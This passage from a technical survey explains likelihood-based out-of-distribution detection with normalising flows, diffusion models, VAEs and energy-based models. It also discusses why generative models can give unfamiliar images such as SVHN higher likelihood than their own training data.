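
A single coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so a flow stacks many of them and varies which part stays unchanged. Real NVP starts with a checkerboard pattern, in which each layer changes half the pixels based on the other half. The log-determinant of the whole stack is the sum of the layers' log-determinants.

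In an autoregressive flow, each element's scale and shift depend on all the elements before it, which again gives a triangular Jacobian. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) compares its own design, which computes a density in one pass but needs D passes to generate a sample, with the earlier inverse autoregressive flow, which generates a sample in one pass but needs D passes to compute the density of a given input. A coupling flow does both in one pass. Slow density evaluation would be a serious drawback for an OOD detector, but slow sampling is not, because the detector never generates samples.

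### Continuous flows and flow matching

Coupling layers keep the determinant cheap by restricting what each layer can do. Continuous flows lift most of that restriction. A network v(x, t) assigns a velocity to every point x at every time t between 0 and 1, and points move according to

dx/dt = v(x, t).

A point that starts as noise at t = 0 becomes data at t = 1, and following the same path backwards turns an input into its noise. Papamakarios and colleagues explain that v can be almost any network, as long as it is smooth enough for exactly one path to pass through each point at each time.

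The log-determinant becomes an integral along the path:

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt.

The divergence ∇·v is the sum of the derivatives ∂v_i/∂x_i, and it measures how fast neighbouring points are moving apart. Density falls as points spread out, which explains the minus sign. The formula comes from treating the flow as a stack of very thin layers. Over a short time ε, a point moves from x to x + εv. The log-determinant of that step is ε times the divergence, plus terms that shrink faster than ε. Adding up the steps gives the integral.

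The one-dimensional example has a continuous version. The velocity v(x, t) = 3 + (x − 3t)/(1 + t) carries each noise value z in a straight line to 3 + 2z. Its divergence is 1/(1 + t), which integrates to log 2 ≈ 0.693 from t = 0 to t = 1, so the log-likelihoods are the same as before.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. Euler's method, the simplest, holds the velocity and the divergence constant within each step. In this example, running it backwards from x gives 0.669 with 10 steps and 0.691 with 100. In a real flow the paths curve, unlike the straight ones here, so Euler's method also makes errors in z.

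Computing the divergence exactly takes D backward passes through the network at every step. Hutchinson's estimator replaces the divergence with uᵀJ_v u, where J_v is the Jacobian of v and u is a random vector whose elements are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. This takes a single backward pass and is correct on average, but it adds random error. The computed likelihood of a continuous flow has some error from the steps and, if used, from the estimator, although the formula is exact and papers often describe the likelihood as exact too.

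Maximum-likelihood training would require following these paths, and differentiating through them, at every training step. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025), a tutorial, identifies this as the bottleneck for high-dimensional data. Flow matching avoids it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a training input X, a noise vector Z and a random time t between 0 and 1.
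2. Mix them to get the point X_t = (1 − t)Z + tX.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between v(X_t, t) and X − Z.

The target X − Z is the velocity of a point moving in a straight line from Z to X. Lines from different pairs pass through the same region in different directions, so minimising squared error trains the network to predict their average velocity. Following this average velocity still turns the noise distribution into the data distribution, although individual points no longer travel along the original lines. The detector computes a likelihood only after training, by solving the equation for each input it scores.

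### Likelihoods from diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from a process that gradually adds noise to data, and trains a network to reverse it. To do this, the network has to estimate ∇ log p_t(x), the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest at time t. Generating an image this way normally involves fresh randomness at every step. However, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives a deterministic equation that produces the same distribution at every time, the probability-flow equation:

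dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x).

Here f is the drift that the noising process applies to each point, not the earlier flow function, and g sets how much noise the process adds. With the network's estimate in place of ∇ log p_t(x), the equation defines a continuous flow. Its log-likelihood is the log-density of the noise at the end of the path plus the integral of the right-hand side's divergence. The integral has a positive sign because time now runs from data to noise.

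A diffusion model trained to generate images can also score them without retraining. Järve and colleagues computed such a score with a diffusion model whose training objective gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. They fitted the model to a classifier's features instead of to pixels, so their score is a feature density and requires a trained classifier.

Likelihoods computed from a diffusion model's probability-flow equation have a weakness that those from maximum-likelihood flows don't share. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when the network's estimate is imperfect, a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the equation's density is close to the density of the data, so a good diffusion model may still give inaccurate likelihoods.

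### The lower bound from variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder generates an input x from a hidden variable z, usually with far fewer dimensions than x. The likelihood is an average over every possible z, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, which is infeasible to compute for images. A second network, the encoder, therefore learns a distribution q(z|x) over the values of z that could plausibly have produced x. This gives a lower bound:

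log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high if x can be reconstructed well from the encoder's values of z. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z).

A VAE's lower bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by an amount that depends on how good the encoder's guess is for that input, and this can change the ranking of inputs. If an ID image has a log-likelihood of −100 and a gap of 5, while an OOD image has −102 and a gap of 1, the bounds are −105 and −103, so the ID image ranks lower. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, narrow the gap by taking a weighted average over several samples of z, though the result is still a lower bound. Energy-based models give log p(x) only up to an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

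### What a likelihood score costs

A likelihood score on raw inputs needs a second model, which a post-hoc score does not, and the amount of computation per input depends heavily on that model's type.

| Score | Extra training | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | Almost none beyond the prediction |
| Coupling flow | A flow | One pass through the flow |
| Continuous flow or diffusion model | A velocity or diffusion network | Often 100 or more network evaluations, plus the divergence |
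| Variational autoencoder | An encoder and a decoder | One encoder pass, and a decoder pass for each sampled z |

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow-matching model and a classifier on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They trained the flow-matching model for up to 1,000,000 steps and the classifier for up to 50,000, with the same number of recordings per step. They computed likelihoods with 100 steps of Euler's method. The networks had different designs, so these step counts don't translate directly into computing time.

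Bomatter and colleagues report that training one flow-matching model on 32×32 images took about 20 hours on L40S graphics processors, and computing 1,000 likelihoods took about six minutes, or 0.36 seconds each. Their tests on 950,000 altered images added roughly 100 hours. Xiao and colleagues report a similar time for their autoencoder, around 0.3 seconds per image. This delay hardly matters for a hospital scan that a doctor will read later, but it is far too long for a car's camera. Computing a score from the flow's noise alone avoids calculating the divergence, but still requires following the path back to z.

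Bomatter and Gouk checked whether a generative model needs much more data by cutting the training set to 125 two-second segments from 25 people. Their best generative score, which tests the flow's noise, still detected a changed sampling rate better than the classifier-based scores did. They checked only this one kind of change, so the result provides little evidence about subtler shifts.

### What the detector cannot know

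A likelihood computed from raw inputs doesn't involve the classifier. If two hospitals train different classifiers on the same recordings, a flow gives each new recording the same score at both, even if one classifier gets it right and the other gets it wrong. The score therefore cannot show which ID inputs are hard for a particular classifier. For example, a photograph of a cat and a dog together may be hard to classify but have an ordinary likelihood.

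Bomatter and Gouk tested how well two scores predict the accuracy of a classifier that labels EEG recordings as normal or abnormal. On ID recordings, MSP predicted accuracy well, except where confidence was highest. The flow-based noise score predicted it poorly for most recordings, although accuracy did drop among the 1% with the most extreme scores. Rejecting the least confident 12% of ID recordings by MSP raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. The noise score raised it only to 80.8%, but its threshold rejected just 1.5% of recordings, so the two gains are not directly comparable. The noise score is not a log-likelihood, but the log-likelihood has the same limitation because neither uses the classifier.

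Because the detector is separate from the classifier, engineers can retrain or replace the classifier without changing the detector. With a post-hoc score, they have to retest the score on each new classifier.

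## Energy-based models and the classifier energy score

An energy-based model (EBM) is a generative model, like a normalising flow, and has to be trained to fit the inputs. The energy score is computed post hoc from the logits of an ordinary classifier. The two detectors are easy to confuse because they share a formula, but only the EBM is a model of p(x).

### How an energy-based model defines a density

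An EBM is a network that takes an input x and returns a single number, the energy E(x). The density is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Low energy E(x) means high density, and the constant Z makes the density integrate to one, so E can be any network that returns a single number. A flow needs invertible layers to get a normalized density.

Z is hard to compute. If only three inputs were possible, with energies 0, 1 and 2, Z would be 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503, and the inputs would have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so the sum would have about 10^7398 terms. Averaging over random images doesn't help either, because nearly all of them look like static and the images that contribute most to Z are extremely rare.

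A detector doesn't need the normalizing constant Z, because −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z and log Z is the same for every input. Ranking inputs by energy therefore gives the same AUROC as ranking them by likelihood, and a threshold set on ID energies flags the same inputs as the corresponding likelihood threshold. Comparing two models by likelihood does require Z. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) also notes that it can be hard to tell whether an EBM is learning at all.

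### Training without the constant

Maximum likelihood training is still possible, because the gradient of the average loss with respect to the network's weights θ doesn't contain Z:

∇_θ loss = E_data[∇_θ E(x)] − E_model[∇_θ E(x′)].

Gradient descent lowers the energy of training inputs and raises the energy of inputs drawn from the model's own distribution. Suppose the three inputs above make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data. The model assigns the first a probability of 66.5%, more than its 50% share, so training raises its energy. It assigns the other two less than their shares, so training lowers their energies. The two terms of the gradient cancel when the model's probabilities match the data.

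The second term requires samples from the model. The usual method, Langevin sampling, starts from noise and repeats the step

x_{i+1} = x_i − (α/2) ∇_x E(x_i) + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance α. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds a small random disturbance. A long enough run with small steps gives nearly correct samples, but researchers can afford only short ones, which makes the gradient biased. Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 steps per update, each costing about as much as a full training step for a classifier. To save time, they usually continued from one of 10,000 stored samples instead of starting again from noise.

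Other methods avoid sampling from the model. Noise-contrastive estimation trains a network to tell training inputs from noise with a known density q(x). With equal amounts of each, the ideal log-odds are log p(x) − log q(x), so adding log q(x) gives log p(x). The noise has to resemble the data, or the network can tell them apart by crude differences.

Score matching fits the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input. That gradient is −∇_x E(x), which doesn't involve Z. The true gradient is unknown, but integration by parts turns the squared error into a quantity that depends only on the model, apart from a constant:

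E_data[ tr(∇²_x log p(x)) + ½ ‖∇_x log p(x)‖² ].

The trace is expensive for images, so sliced score matching estimates it with random vectors, much as Hutchinson's estimator does for continuous flows.

A newer method, energy discrepancy, adds noise to a training input, then adds noise again to produce several alternatives. Training lowers the energy of the original relative to the alternatives. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) tested EBMs trained with this method and with Langevin sampling on 29 datasets. The EBMs classified competitively but generated less realistic records than the other kinds of model.

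### One formula, two detectors

Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that a classifier's logits can define an EBM. If f_k(x) is the logit for class k, let

p(x, k) = exp(f_k(x)) / Z.

Summing over the classes gives p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z, so the energy of the input is

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax probabilities. The resulting model, called a joint energy-based model (JEM), is trained to maximise log p(k|x) + log p(x). Maximising the first term is ordinary classifier training, and maximising the second is EBM training with Langevin samples.

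In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula, called the energy score, to classifiers trained with the first term alone. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score reduced the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC on Textures fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN digit had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

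### Why ordinary training doesn't determine the energy

The following two sets of logits give the same label probabilities but very different energies.

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | −10.02 |

The second set is the first with 5 added to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function g(x) to all of them doesn't change the probabilities or the cross-entropy loss for any input, but it changes the energy from E(x) to E(x) − g(x).

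The value of g(x) can differ from one input to the next. If we choose g(x) = 2E(x), the new energy is −E(x). The altered classifier makes the same predictions with the same loss, but its energy score ranks all inputs in reverse, so an AUROC of 0.91 would become 0.09. More labelled data wouldn't help, because the two classifiers have the same cross-entropy on any dataset. JEM's second training term differs between them because it depends on the energy itself.

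Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) gave the argument for an arbitrary g(x) in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Liu and colleagues had described energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Li, a coauthor of that work, later took a different position in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024), which states that the energy score does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood.

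*TriScore* (2026) describes a related problem in trained classifiers. Some classes get larger logits on ID data even when the image gives no stronger evidence for them, so the raw energy mixes this offset with information about the input. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

### Could the score track density anyway?

The shift argument proves that a classifier can minimize cross-entropy and still have a useless energy. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to produce a useful one, because it raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Suppose a training image from the first class starts with logits (0, 0, 0) and an energy of −1.10. Gradient descent pushes the logits in the proportions 2, −1 and −1, which could take them to (4, −2, −2) and the energy to −4.00. Similar images should then also have low energy.

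This explains why familiar inputs get low energy, but not why unfamiliar ones should get high energy. EBM training raises the energy of the model's own samples, and cross-entropy has no corresponding term. An airplane image that shares features with dog images can therefore get low energy for the same reason a dog image does.

Srinivas and Fleuret found some evidence that ordinary classifiers contain a rough density model. They adjusted random inputs to increase a chosen logit of a CIFAR-100 classifier, then tested whether a separately trained network could identify the class from the resulting images. It was right for 59% of images from the ordinary classifier, 73% when they had trained the classifier's logits to match the data's density, and 16% when they had deliberately worsened the match. However, the ordinary classifier gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. The recognisable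 images show that the logits contain information about classes, but they are weaker evidence that the logits model density.

Burapacheep and Li instead changed the network so that the formula could be interpreted as a density. They scaled the features and class weights to length 1 and assumed that each class's features follow a specific distribution around a mean direction. If the classes are equally common, the log-sum-exp of the logits then equals the log-density of the features, up to scaling and a constant. On ImageNet, this reduced the average FPR@95 on three far-OOD datasets from 38.4% to 15.3%. However, the density is over features rather than images, and the method requires training the classifier differently. The interpretation also depends on the assumed distribution, because the loss still evaluates only the label probabilities.

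The comparison with JEM is the strongest evidence against the view that density explains the energy score's success. Both use the same formula, but only JEM trains it as a density. The table gives the AUROC that Liu and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 networks.

| OOD dataset | Energy score, ordinary classifier | JEM likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.75 |

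JEM, which trains the network to model p(x), did worse on all three datasets, although this training should have helped if the energy score worked because it approximated p(x). The comparison is imperfect because JEM's training is only approximate and its network omitted batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers.

Liu and colleagues' table has another problem. It gives AUROCs on SVHN of 0.64 for Glow, a coupling flow, and 0.43 for IGEBM, an earlier EBM. These match the values that Grathwohl and colleagues reported for the two models' top label probabilities. With likelihood as the score, Glow's AUROC was 0.07 and IGEBM's was 0.63, so the table makes Glow's likelihood look much better at detection than it was and IGEBM's look worse.

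Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers to give low energy to ID images and high energy to a large set of outliers. This cut the average FPR@95 for CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution to this fine-tuning is equivalent to a classifier that separates the ID training images from those outliers. This version of the energy score therefore also doesn't learn p(x), and its success may depend on how well the outliers represent the OOD images used in testing.

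### How well trained energy-based models detect unfamiliar inputs

On SVHN, JEM's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for a Glow model trained without labels. JEM's top label probability did better still, at 0.89. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried the size of the gradient of log p(x), reasoning that density changes sharply around inputs the model would rarely generate. Its AUROC was 0.83.

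Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, asked whether EBMs have a general advantage. They trained each EBM with Langevin sampling, sliced score matching, or VERA, which trains a second network to supply the samples. They compared these EBMs with normalising flows and the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The ID data were CIFAR-10, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. The OOD data included "natural" inputs, such as other image collections and held-out classes, and artificial ones, such as noise and constant images.

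They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportions of ID and OOD inputs. The average relative improvements were as follows.

| EBM training | Compared with the classifier's energy score | Compared with flows |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling | +62.9% | +11.9% |
| VERA | +55.0% | +4.3% |
| Sliced score matching | +36.4% | −4.3% |

The large gains over the classifier partly come from the tabular data. On Segment, a tabular dataset, the classifier's energy score reached 33%, against 98% for the EBM trained with Langevin sampling and 99% for the flow. But with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the classifier's energy score beat every other method, at 63%. Elflein and colleagues concluded that EBMs struggle on high-dimensional data, though less than flows do.

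Adding labels to EBM training, as JEM does, improved detection of natural OOD inputs by 29.6% on average. Labels helped all three EBMs on Fashion-MNIST, by 34% to 51%, but the changes on CIFAR-10's colour photographs were mixed, at −10.8%, +7.3% and −1.2%. On artificial inputs, labels made detection 11.7% worse on average. With more weight on classification, the model's density grew exponentially for inputs far from the training data.

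Training the EBMs on a classifier's features instead of raw images had a larger and more consistent effect. It improved detection of natural OOD images by 53.7% on average, including gains of about 50% for all three methods on CIFAR-10. The researchers took this to mean that EBMs trained on raw images, like flows, have trouble learning what the images show. These experiments used small networks, and some results varied greatly between runs. For example, the EBM trained with Langevin sampling scored 61% on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

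A recent replication found that JEM is still unstable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, trained JEM twice on CIFAR-10 with the original type of sampler, changing only the random seed. Classification accuracy closely matched the original, but the best AUROC on SVHN among seven saved versions was only 0.568 in one run and 0.608 in the other. Early in training the ranking was reversed, with an AUROC as low as 0.338, and one run later alternated between correct and reversed rankings. A practitioner without OOD data wouldn't know which version to keep.

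Both runs collapsed, as did two more with a modified sampler, all between epochs 115 and 132 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). JEM did better on other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.624 to 0.642 on CIFAR-100 and 0.725 to 0.755 on Textures across the four runs. These results come from one architecture and training recipe, and newer methods may avoid the collapse.

Other recent work has improved image generation more clearly than OOD detection. *Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025) learns a field of directions that leads from noise towards real images. Its FID on ImageNet is 1.90, where FID measures how far generated images are from real ones and lower is better. The field defines an energy only if it is the gradient of some function. Wang and Du list OOD detection among the method's uses, but good image generation doesn't guarantee a good ranking of unfamiliar inputs. *Learning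 Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 for an EBM trained together with an autoencoder, but the training data were MNIST's handwritten digits, which are much easier than photographs.

### Reading "energy" in a benchmark

The names in the literature don't reliably separate the two detectors. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), for example, uses "energy-based models (EBM)" for methods that turn a classifier's logits into a score. OpenOOD lists Liu and colleagues' energy score as EBO. A reader has to check how the network was trained to tell which detector a result refers to. If the only loss was cross-entropy on labels, the benchmark has tested another classifier-based score, and its result doesn't show how well an energy-based model would do.

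## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than test images from the dataset it was trained on. They trained Glow, a coupling flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then scored CIFAR-10 test images and the house numbers of SVHN. They also trained it on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

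| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

A typical SVHN image has a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Over 3,072 dimensions, this comes to about 2,290 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which makes its density around e^2290 times as high. Nearly all of the SVHN likelihoods were shifted upwards, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. It was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models didn't remove it. The result turned many researchers away from likelihood as an OOD score.

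The reversal also occurs in models other than Glow. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports it for PixelCNN++ (which predicts each pixel from earlier ones), a variational autoencoder, and even a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixel values. In 2026, it still appeared in the flow-matching model that Bomatter and colleagues trained and in the two flows tested in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The table gives AUROCs for likelihood.

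| Model | CIFAR-10 as ID, SVHN as OOD | SVHN as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.980 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Glow | 0.081 | 0.992 | *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* |
| ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.997 | *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | Not tested | Wang and colleagues |
| Variational autoencoder (64 hidden variables) | 0.09 | Not tested | Wang and colleagues |
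| Multivariate Gaussian | 0.02 | Not tested | Wang and colleagues |

Any explanation has to account for both columns of AUROCs, because the same method fails badly in one direction and is nearly perfect in the other.

### Simple images get high likelihoods

The simplest images get the highest likelihoods. An image of a single colour took only 0.589 bits per dimension under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Within CIFAR-10 itself, Bomatter and colleagues found that images with plain backgrounds got the highest likelihoods, and that likelihood was closely related to the image's compressed PNG file size.

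Tests on altered images separate the effect of simplicity from that of content. Researchers applied 19 kinds of alteration to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured how well likelihood distinguished the altered images from the originals. The AUROC varied greatly between alterations, even though the images still showed the same animals and vehicles.

| Alteration | AUROC of likelihood |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 |
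| Snow | 0.69 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 |

Noise makes a pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, and the detector caught almost every noisy image. Blur makes pixels easier to predict, and blurred images usually got higher likelihoods than the originals. This is strong evidence that likelihood responds mainly to low-level detail. It also explains why the SVHN result depends on which dataset the model was trained on. House numbers are mostly smooth, so a model trained on photographs can predict their pixels easily, while a model trained on house numbers has difficulty predicting the pixels in photographs.

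Nalisnick and colleagues gave a partial mathematical account. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the average image, since the two datasets have similar averages. If the log-likelihood curves downwards from that point, the dataset that varies less around it gets the higher average likelihood. SVHN's pixel variance is 11% to 21% lower than CIFAR-10's, depending on the colour channel. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As a check, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

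*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows that OOD inputs can receive high likelihood even when the model matches the ID distribution exactly. Suppose the ID data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data follow a narrower normal distribution with the same mean. The OOD values tend to be closer to the peak, so the model assigns them a higher density on average than it assigns ID values.

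In many dimensions, a small difference in spread is enough to reverse the ranking almost completely. For example, if the data have 3,072 independent dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID data and 0.9 for OOD data, the OOD variance is 19% lower. The average log-density is then about 292 nats higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, while the log-density of ID inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. The ID input would have the higher log-density in fewer than one ID-OOD pair in 100 million.

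However, 292 nats is only about an eighth of the gap for Glow, so lower variance in individual pixels is probably not the whole explanation. The smoothness of SVHN images likely matters too. The multivariate Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted, which represents correlations between pixels, had an AUROC of only 0.02.

### How coupling layers exploit neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause inside the flow. Larger scales in a coupling layer raise the log-determinant, but they can also push the noise values far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low. The noise values stay near zero if the layer's shift first cancels most of the pixel's value, which requires predicting the pixel accurately from the part of the image that the layer copies.

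For example, if predictions are typically off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the remaining error by 10 and still produce noise of ordinary size. This adds log 10, or 2.30 nats, to the log-likelihood for each pixel value. If predictions are typically off by 0.05, the layer can multiply by 20 and add 3.00 nats. Halving the error therefore adds 0.69 nats, or one bit. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was about one bit per dimension, roughly what we would expect if prediction errors were half as large on SVHN.

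A flow can predict an image's pixels without using information about what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the layers of a Real NVP flow trained on images of clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits accurately, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values in both kinds of image.

A further experiment made it harder to use neighbouring pixels by having each layer of the flow predict the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer's predictions were poor, but the second and third layers reconstructed the missing half of a digit almost perfectly. This was possible because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer had learned to decode it. A flow trained only on clothing could not otherwise infer one half of a digit from the other.

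Based on these findings, Kirichenko and colleagues restricted the networks inside the coupling layers, which lowered the likelihood of the digits relative to the clothing. They also showed that a standard flow can separate two datasets if it is explicitly trained to give one of them low likelihood. The flow therefore has enough capacity to separate them, but ordinary maximum likelihood training doesn't produce this separation.

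Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, though, because the reversal also occurs in models without them. ResFlow uses invertible residual networks instead, and its AUROC was even lower than Glow's. These models all seem to give high likelihood to images whose pixels are easy to predict from one another, and coupling layers are one way of producing that behaviour.

### Density and the typical set

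Another explanation concerns high-dimensional distributions in general. The point with the highest density can lie in a region that almost never produces a sample.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, the log-density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072, and the log-density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, and the chance of drawing one within half the usual distance of it is less than 1 in 10^424.

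This happens because probability is density multiplied by volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, and the higher density near the centre can't make up for that. The thin shell that contains almost all the samples is the Gaussian's typical set. More generally, a distribution's typical set consists of inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution, which is the entropy.

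If images followed this Gaussian, the all-zero image would have the highest density, and a detector that flags only low density would accept it. According to the typical-set explanation, SVHN images similarly lie where the CIFAR-10 distribution has high density but very little total probability. Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then rank SVHN images above typical CIFAR-10 images by likelihood. This explanation suggests flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, which is one of several corrections researchers have tried.

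The explanation fits SVHN better than it fits other datasets. Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on the celebrity faces of CelebA, and likelihood had an AUROC of 0.496. The likelihoods of the faces and the CIFAR-10 images largely overlap, so many faces fall in the typical set as measured by likelihood, even though CIFAR-10 has no class for faces. High density in an empty region therefore can't explain why the detector misses these faces.

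### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. They argue that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so its density on SVHN should be zero. On this view, the high likelihoods must be errors in the fitted model.

They raise two main objections to the typical-set view. The first is that the view requires the two distributions to overlap, which would make perfect detection impossible. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the unavoidable error can be tiny. The two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9 overlap everywhere, but a score computed from both densities would rank all but a few pairs in a billion correctly.

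Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose we flip a biased coin 100 times, with a 75% chance of heads each time. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads, so it leaves out the sequence of 100 heads, even though that is the single most likely sequence. If we added that sequence and removed one with 75 heads, the set would stay the same size and become slightly more probable. So we can't justify preferring the typical set by its small size and high total probability.

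Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that a very small model error can make OOD images more likely than ID images. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 100 OOD images that should have probability zero. If the model moves just over 0.01% of its probability evenly onto the OOD images, each becomes slightly more likely than any ID image. The average negative log-likelihood on ID data rises by only about 0.0001 nats, and the model would generate an OOD image about once in 10,000 samples, so neither test likelihood nor image quality would reveal the problem.

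Real images would need a far larger difference in volume, but such differences arise more easily in many dimensions. For SVHN to have e^2290 times the density of CIFAR-10 and still have little total probability, it must occupy a region smaller by more than that factor, which is about 2.1 per dimension. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider such differences plausible because far more pixel combinations produce a textured image than a smooth one.

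Experiments that trained models to give particular OOD images low likelihood support the view that estimation matters. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with flows. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath later did it with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihood of ID images could stay high. Two models can therefore fit CIFAR-10 about equally well while one gives SVHN high likelihood and the other gives it low likelihood. Earlier results for energy-based models also support this view, since JEM, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.67 on SVHN.

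None of this establishes what density the true CIFAR-10 distribution assigns to SVHN images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap can't be tested. The dispute therefore matters less in practice than it might seem. Even if they are right, a practitioner with only ID data would have to assume something about where the error lies to correct it, because the error barely affects the likelihood of those data.

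### Entropy

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* analyses the reversal using an equation from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p_θ the fitted model. Then

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

The left side is positive when ID inputs have the higher average log-likelihood. H is entropy, which is lower for more predictable images, and each KL term measures how badly the model fits a distribution. The equation holds because the average of −log p_θ(x) over any distribution equals that distribution's entropy plus its KL divergence from the model. A reversal occurs when the OOD data's entropy is lower than the ID data's by more than their KL term is higher.

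In the Glow results, a model trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN, so the entropy of SVHN can't be much above that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 reached 2.389 on SVHN. The KL divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least about 0.33 bits per dimension, or roughly 700 nats per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits SVHN much worse than it could, but the raw likelihood doesn't show this because the difference in entropy between the two datasets is even larger.

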